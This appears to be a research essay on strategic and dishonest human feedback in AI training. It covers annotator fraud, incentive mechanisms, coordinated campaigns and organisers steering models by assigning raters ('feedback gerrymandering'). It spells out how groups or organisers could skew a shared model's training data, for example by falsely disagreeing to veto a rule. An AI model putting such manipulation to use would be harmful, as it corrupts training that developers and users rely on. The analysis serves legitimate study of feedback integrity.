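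For the college-admissions company, this suggests that adding "your answers affect other students" to the feedback form might achieve little. The company could instead ask customers to choose as if they didn't know whether their family would be rich or poor. This request would probably have a smaller effect than in the experiment, where dictators faced a real chance of receiving less money.

Among people who trained an AI, these results agree with those of Treiman and colleagues. Their participants rejected about as many unfair offers when training an AI for strangers as for themselves, and the Frankfurt dictators were about as generous when they trained an algorithm for strangers as for their own pair. Treiman and colleagues also found that people gave up money to train an AI for strangers, but they found this by comparing trainers with people who didn't train an AI. The Frankfurt dictators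 all trained an algorithm, so their results don't include this comparison.

In these experiments, people with no personal stake in the AI trained it as considerately as people who had one. This is mildly good news for developers who might worry that annotators like Katya, whose project didn't require her to use the finished chatbot, won't care what it learns. However, the participants were told clearly what their choices would do, whereas Katya's managers told her almost nothing.

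### Training your own recommendations

Lauren Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that the idea for her experiments came from her own social media feed. She swipes past some videos quickly, or avoids clicking on them, so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, studied this behaviour in 750 people using a music player. They told some participants that the player's algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adjust their behaviour in this way in daily life.

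This shows that people respond to what they believe an algorithm learns from, even when the songs are the same. It doesn't show how many of the extra clicks were false. Suppose a listener enjoys six songs out of ten but usually presses "like" only for her two favourites. If she is told that the algorithm learns from likes and then presses the button for all six, her likes triple even though they are all truthful.

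She might also skip a slow song she enjoys because she fears the player will play only slow songs for the rest of the day. An analyst who reads the skip as "she dislikes this song" would be wrong, but the skip is accurate as an instruction to the player, because she does want fewer slow songs. A count of strategic behaviour on such platforms will include both cases, though only the second resembles a misreport.

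Steering your own feed is also much easier than steering a shared model. A music player learns what to play next from one listener, so her choices almost entirely determine what it learns. She can hear within minutes whether a skip has worked, and she doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do. Someone who rates answers for a shared chatbot has none of these advantages. The figure of nearly half is therefore much too high an estimate of strategic misreporting in a shared model. It does suggest that many people are willing to adjust their behaviour for an algorithm when the method is simple and they benefit themselves.

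Those habits could still affect a shared model if users misunderstand what their feedback does. Suppose a student believes the thumbs-down button trains only her own copy of a college-admissions assistant. She already knows about the Pell Grant, so she gives a thumbs-down to every answer that explains it, including good ones. If the company uses her clicks to train the shared model, they count against an explanation that other students need.

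## Paid annotators and what their pay rewards

Most paid annotators have little to gain from changing a shared model, but they could lose their fee. Their false answers come mainly from rushing, handing the work to a chatbot and guessing which answer a reviewer wants. In recent tests, fewer than one in ten people rushed or used a chatbot on Prolific, a platform built for academic research. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online tasks, the rates were between just over 40% and over 80%. Little of this behavior is strategic misreporting, because these people aren't trying to change the model. But the way companies check annotators' work can give them a financial reason to hide an unusual opinion.

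The evidence about motives is indirect. Treiman and colleagues' participants gave up a few cents to teach an AI fairness, so people who work online for small sums can care about what a model learns. Unlike Katya, though, they had been told exactly what their choices would do. People who take surveys for money are closer to her position. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, point out that someone who fills in a political survey may see her opinion change something, while a participant in a scientific survey gets only the payment. An annotator who will never use the model she rates also gets only the payment.

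### Lying to get the work

Researchers often ask screening questions before a paid task, and some people lie to pass them. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* reports a University of Pennsylvania study in which 10% to 23% of respondents misled researchers about their eligibility for a paid survey on flu vaccination. Even small payments led people to lie.

Researchers can also catch false claims by asking about a health condition that doesn't exist. In *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality*, 14.4% of 6,750 people on MTurk said they had such a condition, compared with 0.5% of 4,134 people in a panel recruited by random sampling. Some of these people may have ticked the box without reading it.

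Chandler and Paolacci (2017) warn in *Lie for a Dime* that a modest rate of lying can do a lot of damage when the people a developer wants are rare. Suppose 1,000 workers apply to judge medical answers, a task reserved for nurses. Twenty of them are nurses, and 10% of the other 980 claim to be. Then 98 of the 118 people who pass the screening are impostors, even though about 90% of the applicants told the truth. A company that paid low-income students to comment on the Pell Grant could likewise end up with a panel made up mostly of other people.

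Annotators tell these lies about who they are to get work. The lies show that some people will deceive a client for a few dollars, but once hired, an annotator has no further reason to lie about which answer she prefers unless her pay also depends on the answer she chooses.

### Rushed answers and borrowed ones

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who reads them should agree with one and disagree with the other. On MTurk, over 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, so people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite. Overall, 48% of MTurk participants answered the opposites alike. Restricting the sample to experienced workers with approval ratings above 95% only reduced this to 43%. The share was 1% on Connect, a newer platform, and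 0% on Prolific.

An approval rating may not mean much because nearly everyone has a high one. MTurk also gives a "Masters" qualification to workers who do well across many tasks, and they lose it if they stop passing Amazon's statistical monitoring. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, asked workers five trivial questions, including what 17 − 12 is and whether a person with cancer is likely to feel glad. In the pilot, about 80% to 85% of ordinary workers failed at least one, but hardly any Masters did. The risk of losing the qualification may make Masters careful, or Amazon may have selected workers who were already careful.

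Some failed attention checks are ordinary lapses in concentration, which people have even when they watch videos for fun. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a critique of earlier MTurk research that took failed attention checks as a sign of bots.

Annotators can also use chatbots to get through the work. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy and recorded what people copied and pasted. They suspected someone of using a chatbot if that person copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted to using one.

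| | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|
| Answered contradictory statements alike (Kay, 2024 data) | 0% | 43–48% |
| Probably used a chatbot (Xu and Malkin, 2025 data) | 8% | 84% |

Both studies paid the same on each platform, so the fee itself can't explain the gap. Xu and Malkin also found that 41% of their MTurk participants shared closely related internet addresses, so some of these accounts may have belonged to one person or an organised group.

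When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. The request may have worked, but 8% of 50 is only four people, so the drop could be chance. When asked afterwards, every Prolific participant denied using AI, including those whose pasting had revealed it. A Prolific experiment from early 2026 points to a similar rate. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) excluded 23 of 290 people, again 8%, because they had pasted text into instructions they were supposed to write themselves.

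These rates count people who pasted text, so they apply more directly to annotators who write ideal answers or grading criteria than to those who only click on the better of two answers and have nothing to paste. The rates may be out of date, since AI agents that can complete a whole survey in a browser weren't generally available when Xu and Malkin collected their data. The agents they tested later often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys that weren't meant for them.

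Rushed answers and answers taken from chatbots affect a model differently. If one click in ten is random, an answer that 80% of people prefer appears to have 77% support, and its lead in the fitted scores falls from 1.39 points to 1.21, but it still ranks first. Chatbots' answers aren't random in this way. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 30% of the human answers asked drone operators to delete people's data, but only 11% of the suspected chatbot answers did. An annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better replaces her own opinion with one that many other annotators may also be submitting.

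### When pay rewards the expected answer

Developers try to catch careless work with golden questions, comparisons for which they have already decided the right answer. Some also check how often each annotator agrees with the others. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tried the first method with 90 people on Prolific. Each judged nine pairs of AI answers, two of which were golden questions, and could earn a bonus by getting both right. Those who got both right were also more accurate on the other seven pairs.

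So golden questions can identify careful annotators. The result doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was offered it. "Accurate" must also mean agreeing with the preferences already recorded for those pairs, so a careful annotator with unusual taste would count as inaccurate.

Suppose an annotator grew up poor and prefers the college-admissions answer that explains the Pell Grant. She thinks 80% of the other annotators prefer the answer that leaves it out, and she earns 10 cents whenever her choice matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. She can expect to earn 2 cents on average for choosing the answer she prefers and 8 cents for choosing the other. Over 100 such comparisons, she would earn $6 less by answering honestly. Golden questions, which check annotators against preset answers, create the same incentive if the developer took those answers from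 an earlier majority. She can't tell which comparisons are golden, so to pass them she has to guess the expected answer every time.

The annotator lies to earn her fee, so her misreport isn't strategic, but it adds support to the answer that was already ahead, as the cautious ballots did in Kube and Puppe's experiment. If 30% of annotators prefer the grant explanation and half of them hide it, the majority appears to be 85% instead of 70%, and its lead in the fitted scores roughly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.73 points. The developer will see agreement between annotators rise and will probably conclude that the annotators' work has improved.

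Agreement is a sensible test when a question has a right answer that careful people can find, such as whether a summary leaves out a date. For questions of taste, a developer could limit golden questions to cases where one answer is plainly useless, because an annotator who fails those isn't reading, whatever her opinions are.

### How reluctant people are to lie for money

Many people won't give a false answer even when it would earn them more money. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 experiments with 44,390 people in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, a participant tosses a coin or rolls a die in private, reports the result, and earns more for some results than for others. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the researchers know how often each result should come up.

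If reporting heads on a coin toss pays $1 and reporting tails pays nothing, honest people earn 50 cents on average and people who always claim heads earn $1. Participants earned about 62 cents, giving up roughly three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. That means just under a quarter of the people who got tails claimed heads, assuming nobody who got heads claimed tails. That rate is close to the top of the range in the flu vaccination survey.

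Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made almost no difference to what people reported. People who reported repeatedly claimed slightly less, so practice didn't make them more dishonest. Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why so many tell the truth. The two explanations they could not rule out both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

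The wish to appear honest does less to keep people truthful about opinions than about facts, because no one can check whether an annotator really preferred a blunt answer. In one experiment by Abeler and colleagues, a computer made the random draw, so the researchers could check each report afterwards. People exaggerated less than when the draw was private. In another experiment, the researchers raised the chance of drawing the high-paying result from 10% to 60%, and the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. An annotator who falsely picks the popular answer arouses little suspicion, because many honest people would pick it too.

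An opinion is also easier to misreport than a coin toss, because an annotator comparing two decent answers can persuade herself that she prefers the expected one, while a person who sees tails knows it was tails. We should therefore expect more than a quarter of annotators with a minority opinion to hide it if doing so guaranteed them a bonus.

The coin-toss figure is a poorer guide to lies meant to steer a model, because participants knew which report paid and got the money at once, whereas Dora had to work out a complicated ranking for a gain that might never come. People in these experiments lied for a few cents, so a small gain doesn't rule out lying, but an unclear one gives people much less reason to overcome their reluctance to lie.

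### Why strategy is hard to see in the data

A developer who looks for strategic annotators by checking for contradictory answers may also flag honest people, who sometimes contradict themselves too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as number of dependent children, years of life a transplant would add and time on the waiting list. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed every attention check changed their answers to the same pair about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, although they had nothing to gain by doing so.

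Participants changed their minds more often when the choice was difficult. Some seemed to simplify their reasoning over time and consider fewer features, while others varied without a clear pattern. Models trained to predict the least consistent participants' choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher than for consistent participants. A check for contradictions would flag many of these participants but miss someone who told the same lie every time.

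Comparing annotators' scores with their stated priorities isn't a reliable way to detect misreporting either. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who first rated how much they cared about seven qualities in AI answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then scored 29,347 answers. People who said they valued a quality favoured models that other participants considered strong on it, but they didn't favour answers that ranked higher on measures of that quality computed from the text. An analyst using those measures could wrongly conclude that people had misreported their priorities or their scores.

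More specific statements were a better guide to people's choices. For example, people who asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length. But information about an individual improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone together improved predictions by 1.11 points. Most people had contributed only about six conversations, too few to show reliably which of their scores were unusual for them.

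Ellis and Huang measured the gap between people's choices and their written instructions when people had a financial stake in being understood. Their 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar pairs. An AI that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, and an AI that saw only the instructions predicted 71%. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Participants picked the AI that served them better no more often than chance. Lotteries differ from chatbot answers, but if more than a quarter of people's choices differ from what their own instructions imply, a mismatch is weak evidence of lying.

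Working conditions could produce patterns that look even more like strategy. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that annotators under strain, such as those who have spent hours reading disturbing material, may start to prefer a different kind of answer. Suppose rested annotators choose a comforting reply over a practical one half the time, and strained annotators choose it 70% of the time. If half the clicks come from strained annotators, the comforting reply wins 60% of the time, which gives it a lead of about 0.4 points. Collecting more clicks under the same conditions won't remove that lead, because the errors all favor the same reply. An analyst who sees a group of workers shift together might suspect a campaign. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test for this effect but haven't measured it.

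A developer could learn more by randomly varying whether annotators' clicks train the model and whether a false answer could help the annotators. Tiredness, unusual tastes and changes of mind should then affect every group about equally.

### Charging people for their influence

Payments can also make honesty the most profitable answer. The best-known scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists. Applied to the Pell Grant, it would work like this:

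1. The company asks each person how many dollars the full explanation is worth to her, compared with leaving it out. The number can be negative.
2. It adds up the numbers and includes the explanation if the total is positive.
3. For each person, it works out what it would have decided without her.
4. If her answer changed the decision, she pays the amount that the others lost by the change. Otherwise she pays nothing.

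Suppose a student values the explanation at $6 and two richer customers each value it at −$2. The total is $2, so the company includes it. Without her the total would have been −$4, so she pays $4 and comes out $2 ahead. Claiming $60 wouldn't change the decision or her bill. If the explanation were worth only $3 to her, the honest total would be −$1 and the company would leave it out. She could get it included by claiming $6, but she would pay $4 for something worth $3 to her. She can't gain by misstating her value because her claim affects only whether the explanation is included, not the price she pays for it.

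Few people could put a dollar value on a paragraph about financial aid. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) ask for pairwise comparisons instead. In their example, a local electricity market, households compare different ways of shifting their power use. The planner fits a Bradley–Terry model to each household's comparisons to estimate its costs, then uses the estimates to choose the plan and the payments.

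Errors in the estimates leave a little room for manipulation. Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no one can gain more than an amount roughly proportional to d/√K, where d is the number of features that determine a household's costs and K is the number of comparisons it answers. As with the median method, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this limit.

The proof assumes that the planner knows how consistently each person chooses. This matters a great deal because someone who clicks inconsistently looks just like someone who hardly cares. Keswani and colleagues' participants differed widely in consistency, so a developer who assumed they were all equally consistent would misjudge how strongly some of them felt. Landolt and colleagues tested the method in a numerical simulation, not on people. The method also wouldn't give Katya a reason to concentrate. If she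 doesn't care how the model turns out, she gains nothing from lying or from reading carefully.

### Rewarding accuracy and agreement

When answers can be checked later, a platform can reward accurate workers with more influence. In Hao and Duan (2026), *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, workers report how likely it is that one of two answers is correct, for instance about whether a road is congested. The platform averages their reports using a weight for each worker, checks road sensors later, and raises or lowers the weights according to accuracy. Hao and Duan prove that workers who want lasting influence do best by reporting what they believe. The platform's total shortfall compared with following the best worker from the start grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.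 They show that it need not shrink towards zero if the platform uses a median instead. Their experiments fine-tune models on real datasets, so they can't test whether workers would understand the scheme. The scheme also depends on a later check of the correct answer, which isn't available for questions such as whether an answer about abortion was fair.

Peer prediction is meant for questions like that, where nobody can check the answer. It pays people for agreeing with each other, but subtracts the agreement that would arise anyway. Here is a simple version for yes-or-no judgments:

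1. Two annotators judge some of the same answers and some different ones.
2. The company calculates how often they agree on the same answer.
3. It subtracts how often one annotator's verdict on one answer matches the other's verdict on a different answer.
4. It pays them in proportion to the difference.

Suppose both annotators find 80% of answers polite and agree on 90% of the answers they share. Their verdicts on two unrelated answers match 68% of the time, so they score 90 − 68 = 22 points. If both say "polite" every time without reading, they agree 100% of the time on both shared and unrelated answers, so they score zero. An annotator who expects her partner to be honest does best by being honest too, as long as her partner is more likely to find an answer polite when she does.

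That condition fails for the annotator who wants the Pell Grant explained. Suppose half the answers explain it, and she approves only those while her partner approves only the others. If she reports honestly, they never agree on an answer they both rate, but their verdicts on unrelated answers match half the time, so she scores −50 points. She would score +50 by reporting what she expects her partner to say. Peer prediction can get people to report a quality that they all perceive imperfectly, but it still penalizes real differences in taste.

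Groups can also defeat peer prediction. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested a version of it in a repeated online game in 2014. Players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers, while most players paid without the scheme told the truth. A flat fee may therefore be safer for questions of taste. It gives annotators no reason to hide their opinions, though they earn just as much if they click without reading.

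## People with a stake, and organised groups

People who stand to gain from a result often skew their judgments in its favour. In a national poll, American football coaches ranked their own teams about two places too high, and participants in an art competition gave direct rivals lower scores when they had to share the prize money. Organised campaigns can also influence people whose personal stake is tiny. In Britain's 2019 election, one website's recommendation gained the Liberal Democrats about 4.5 percentage points. Invited stakeholders may have both a stake in the model and a campaign behind them, while Katya had neither when she trained her model.

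### Coaches who rank their own teams

In the late 2000s, a poll of coaches helped decide which American college football teams played in the most lucrative games of the season. Each coach ranked the 25 best teams and could include his own. Kotchen and Potoski studied the polls from 2005 to 2010 in *Conflicts of interest distort public evaluations* (2014).

Many coaches ranked the same teams, so the researchers could compare a coach's ranking of a team with the rankings of coaches who had no connection to it. Computer rankings provided a second comparison, free of any coach's interests. The researchers could also measure how much money each coach's team stood to gain, because the big games paid out under known rules.

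In a 2011 draft of the study, coaches ranked their own team more than two places too high on average, and other teams in their conference (league) nearly one place too high. They also favoured teams they had beaten, which made their own record look better. When they ranked teams competing for the big games, an extra $3.3 million to $5 million for their own team was associated with a ranking about one place higher.

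Some of this bias may be sincere, since a coach sees his own players every day and may think more highly of them than other people do. Such admiration explains the link to payouts less well, because a coach has no obvious reason to admire a team more when its success would pay him more.

About 60 coaches voted each year, so one coach who moved his team up two places improved its average rank by only about 0.03. Coaches apparently inflated their own teams' rankings anyway, much as German voters abandon hopeless candidates without expecting to decide the district. The average inflation of two places doesn't show how many coaches did this, because every coach might have added two places or one in five might have added ten.

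### Marking down a rival

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, created a conflict of interest so they could compare behaviour with and without it. The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* describes the design. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer, submitted them to one of several exhibitions, and scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10 in each round. Pictures with high scores were displayed and earned money for the artist. In one version, every displayed picture earned a fixed amount, while in the other, the artists whose pictures were displayed split the reward.

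Suppose an exhibition divides $12 equally among the pictures it displays, and three are good enough to go on display, including the reviewer's own. She earns $4. If she gives one of the other two a score low enough to keep it out, she earns $6. Under fixed payments, the same low score would earn her nothing extra.

*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022), a survey of contests in which competitors judge one another, reports that when artists shared the reward, reviewers gave lower scores to people who had submitted to the same exhibition than to everyone else. When payments were fixed, reviewers scored both groups about the same. If they simply disliked pictures that resembled their own, the gap should have appeared under both payment schemes, so the comparison is good evidence of strategic scoring.

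The false scores also did some damage. Balietti and colleagues collected 23,627 outside ratings of the pictures and found that competition led reviewers to reject more pictures. The average quality of those on display didn't improve, because reviewers also rejected more good work. Reviewers agreed with each other less, too. Annotators who hide unusual opinions to earn a bonus increase agreement, so a developer can't treat either a rise or a fall in agreement as a sign of honesty.

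Olckers and Walsh describe similar behaviour outside the art game:

- Employees gave lower grades to colleagues who were eligible for the same promotion, and tended to inflate the grades of colleagues who weren't.
- Entrepreneurs in India reported on one another's businesses much less accurately when the reports affected who received a grant. They favoured friends and relatives.
- Students who competed for a bonus by preparing letters under-counted their rivals' letters and marked down the quality of the work. They relied more on the quality marks, where a lie is harder to prove.

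The third result is the most worrying for feedback on AI, because annotators mostly judge quality. Suppose the college-admissions company invites private admissions consultants to rate its assistant. If the assistant explains financial aid well, some families will stop paying for advice. A consultant who calls a thorough explanation "confusing" protects her business, and nobody can show she didn't find it confusing.

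In contests, organisers can remove this incentive by ensuring that the marks competitors give don't affect their own chances. For example, they can split the competitors into two groups, count only nominations from one group to the other, and pick the winner from a group chosen at random. This wastes a lot of information. The winner is guaranteed, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular competitor, compared with half under the best known alternative.

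A shared model doesn't allow the same separation, since everyone who helps train it may be affected by it. But a company can still ask consultants about essay deadlines and not about financial aid.

### What a campaign supplies

Nicholls and Hayton (2020) describe tactical voting against Brexit, Britain's departure from the European Union, as a coordination problem. A voter needed to find an acceptable candidate who might win, and needed like-minded voters to choose the same one.

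A campaign can solve this by naming the candidate to vote for. The Canadian voters who saw estimates of party strength but got no advice didn't change their behaviour. A recommendation leaves voters less to work out, and those who trust the campaign don't need to understand the calculation.

Organising also changes what people can expect to achieve. In the pool of 300 annotators, 51 of the 100 people who shared Dora's preferences had to submit her false ranking before their favourite won. If they care only about which option wins, they gain nothing when 20 of them do it. An organiser with 60 promises can send those people the ranking and tell them that the plan will work if at least 51 keep their word. Nobody in the group needs to find the ranking herself or believe that her own answer will decide the result.

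Campaigns may not need people to misreport their preferences, however. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers, 800 preferred the answer that leaves out the Pell Grant, giving that answer a lead of 1.39 points. If an association of school counsellors recruits another 100 people who sincerely want the grant explained, the lead falls to 0.98. If it recruits 600, the lead disappears. Where anyone can give feedback, recruiting supporters is simpler than teaching them a false ranking. Coordinated lying becomes more useful when the developer has fixed who takes part.

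### How many votes a recommendation moves

In 2019 several websites told British opponents of Brexit which party to vote for in their constituency. One belonged to Best for Britain, which used national polls to estimate opinion in each constituency and usually recommended whichever party had the best chance of beating the Conservatives.

The website recommended the Liberal Democrats in places where they were already strong, so simply comparing places with and without the recommendation would overstate its influence. Hanretty's *Tactical voting advice sites* therefore compares constituencies where the website's estimates put the Liberal Democrats just ahead of the next pro-European party with those where they were just behind. These places should have been very similar except for the recommendation. The Liberal Democrats did about 4.5 percentage points better where the website recommended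 them, roughly twice the usual advantage of already holding the seat. The estimate stayed about the same after accounting for sitting MPs and the presence of other pro-European candidates.

The advice may have changed the votes of fewer than 4.5% of voters in each constituency. Where the Liberal Democrats narrowly missed the recommendation, it usually went to their rival, so the comparison combines the votes they gained where they were recommended with the votes they lost where the rival was. If the two effects were equal, the advice moved a little over 2% of voters each way. That is plausible given that Hanretty cites a British Election Study estimate that 6% of people named such websites as a source of information, although Best for Britain claimed 3.8 million visitors to its own site.

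The effect seems to have depended on the website. Pack's *Did tactical voting sites benefit the Liberal Democrats?* reports Hanretty's earlier estimates, which adjusted for differences between constituencies. The estimated effect of a recommendation was about 5 points for Best for Britain (95% interval 4 to 6) and 2.6 points for Remain United, a less popular website (interval 1.1 to 4.1).

Campaigns have also moved votes under much harsher conditions. In Russia, the opposition politician Alexei Navalny ran Smart Voting, a project that told opponents of the ruling party, United Russia, which candidates to support. According to Ridl's *How smart is smart voting*, its support gave candidates in St Petersburg's 2019 municipal elections an extra 7% of the vote, after allowing for their personal characteristics, their parties and how competitive each contest was. Turchenko and Golosov (2021), in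 *Smart enough to make a difference?*, also conclude that the campaign made a significant difference. This evidence is weaker than Hanretty's because Smart Voting may have picked candidates who were promising for reasons the researchers couldn't measure.

The extra votes may not have come from people who gave up a favourite. In *The impact of smart voting on the 2020 elections*, Turchenko also finds an effect in the following year's elections, but thinks it probably came from opposition supporters who hadn't voted before. They would count as new participants, like those the school counsellors might recruit, and most of them may have misreported nothing.

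Tactical voting advice can also do little where the contest isn't close or voters have no acceptable second choice. UK Election Analysis concludes that tactical voting in 2024 probably didn't decide most seats, and that it works best when voters form broad coalitions with similar values. A campaign about a chatbot's rules would need a compromise that its supporters could accept. It could more easily unite people who want the Pell Grant explained in different ways than people who disagree about abortion.

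### Users who push an algorithm together

Some social media users already try to influence what an algorithm shows other people. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 Americans on Prolific in May 2025. Sixty-eight said they had deliberately interacted with content to change their own recommendations, and 20 said they had done so to change other people's. Twenty said they had avoided content to change other people's recommendations. In total, 32 had tried to influence other people's feeds in at least one of these ways.

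With 100 respondents, the true share among similar people could be from about 23% to 42%. The question asked whether they had ever done it, so the figure doesn't measure how many of their clicks were strategic. Most of the 20 who had boosted content wanted to help creators they liked or supported. Those who had avoided content often wanted to stop harmful or political posts from spreading.

As with the extra likes on the music player, many of these clicks may be truthful, but not all of them are. Someone who dislikes fantasy novels might like every video about one author's fantasy series because she thinks the platform is hiding that author. She would then be misreporting her taste to the algorithm.

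Groups organise this behaviour openly. Fedorova and colleagues describe book lovers on TikTok who encouraged each other to interact with the work of marginalised authors. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to recommendation algorithms, cites research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared videos to resist what they saw as the suppression of marginalised groups. These examples show that people will coordinate their feedback without pay, but they don't show how much effect it had.

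Fedorova and colleagues simulated the possible effect with records from Goodreads, a website where readers list and review books. They trained a language model to recommend books, first on the real records and then on altered ones. In the altered versions, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books each added one of ten little-known books to their list, plus one, three or seven earlier books by the same little-known authors.

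The original model mostly recommended popular books, even to readers with unusual tastes. After the change, recommendations could improve a great deal for the readers who wanted the little-known books, while overall accuracy barely fell. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, a recommender with limited data may learn only the majority's tastes, and false interest from part of the majority can make a minority's taste detectable. If the false interest is too strong, though, the algorithm starts treating those majority readers as part of the minority and gives them worse recommendations.

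The customers who click on the Pell Grant answer for other students' sake could have the same effect on a shared assistant. But the effect in the simulation required a disciplined group made up of 80% of the majority, and real campaigns seldom get close to that level of participation.

People with commercial motives could coordinate in the same way to manipulate the leaderboards that Fleisig and colleagues studied.

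### Public input on how a chatbot should behave

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. The two organisations chose a sample that resembled the country in age, gender, income and region. Polis, an online tool for large consultations, showed participants one short statement at a time. They could agree, disagree or pass, and could add statements for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned widely supported statements into a written constitution and trained a model to follow it.

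Participants had little to base a strategy on. They could read one another's statements, but Polis doesn't show a running vote total next to each one, though an organiser can let people see a map of the opinion groups as they form. Each statement also got its own vote, so participants could support a compromise without giving up their vote for a favourite.

The way the organisers chose statements could have let a small, organised group come close to vetoing a rule that most people wanted. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and the organisers favoured statements that had support in every group. The measure they used roughly multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. If 90% of a group of 800 people and 60% of a group of 200 agree with a statement, the product is 0.54. If two thirds of the smaller group's supporters then falsely disagree, its rate falls to 20% and the product to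 0.18, although overall agreement falls only from 84% to 76%. To do this, the participants would have needed to know about the measure and coordinate, but the organisers had recruited them separately.

In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab invited about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants answered a survey before and after reading briefing material, talking in small groups and questioning experts. They could learn what others thought, which makes it easier to misreport preferences strategically, but the survey didn't bind Meta. Someone who changed their answer after the discussion may have changed their mind rather than misreported their preference.

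In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to rank chatbot answers to sensitive requests and explain their rankings. It compared the results with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, and then decided which changes to make. A participant who wanted to steer the document would have had to predict both the other participants' rankings and OpenAI's decision.

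None of these organisers reported testing for strategic answers, so we can't estimate a rate from their exercises. There is some reason to expect a low rate, because people selected by an organiser usually don't know each other and a campaign can't get its members into the sample. A company that opened the same vote to anyone online would lose that protection, and the groups with the most at stake would have the strongest reason to organise.

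### Steering a model with honest answers

The organiser of a large programme can also influence the result, because each person judges only some of the answers and the organiser decides who judges which ones. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) show that the organiser can use these assignments to steer the model even if every participant tells the truth.

Their simplest example has two participants. Alice is more likely than Bob to call an answer about health unsafe, and the reverse is true for politics. If Alice judges the politics answer and Bob judges the health answer, the model probably learns that few answers are unsafe. If they swap, it probably learns that more are, even though each person still judges one answer.

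Liu and colleagues prove that the effect can reverse majorities. In the smallest case their theorem covers, 27 people have preferences among three options, A, B and C. Fifteen prefer A to B, 15 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer A to C. The organiser asks each person to compare just one pair, with nine people judging each pair. For some groups with these majorities, the organiser can assign people to pairs so that the minority view wins 6 to 3 on all three. The organiser must know in advance how everyone would answer to do this.

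A real organiser would have to predict people's answers from their earlier ones. To test this, Liu and colleagues took existing data in which many people had judged the same chatbot replies, and simulated collecting only some of those judgments. An algorithm used each person's past judgments to assign people to new replies, aiming to collect as many "unsafe" verdicts as possible without seeing the new verdicts beforehand. It also had to keep everyone's workload, the number of judges per reply and the demographic mix of the judges the same. The researchers then trained a small language model on the honest verdicts and had it classify replies it had never seen.

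The table compares these models with the average of six models trained on assignments that ignored people's past judgments:

| People and workload | Change in share of replies flagged as unsafe, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 104 people, 3 replies each, first set of replies | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 104 people, 3 replies each, second set of replies | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| 144 people, 3 replies each | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
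| 144 people, 9 replies each | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first result is very large but clearly not typical. The interval for the second only just excludes zero, and Liu and colleagues note that the result of its statistical test depends on how they calculate the uncertainty. The last could be due to chance, and an earlier comparison with two other neutral assignments gave −5.5 points. In that design, models trained on different neutral assignments differed on 13% of decisions on average, so who judges what can matter a lot even when nobody is trying to steer the model.

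The results were steadier for video clips, which 48 people had rated for how hazardous they looked. On a 100-point scale, the model's scores rose by 3.6 points (interval 2.4 to 4.9) when assignments were chosen to raise them, and fell by 3.5 points (2.6 to 4.4) when assignments were chosen to lower them.

The organiser has to know what a rater is harsh about. Knowing that she is always harsh doesn't help, because her workload is fixed and her harshness enters the data equally often whichever videos she rates. When Liu and colleagues kept each person's unusual past ratings but shuffled which videos they belonged to, the gap between the upward and downward models fell from 7.0 points to roughly zero.

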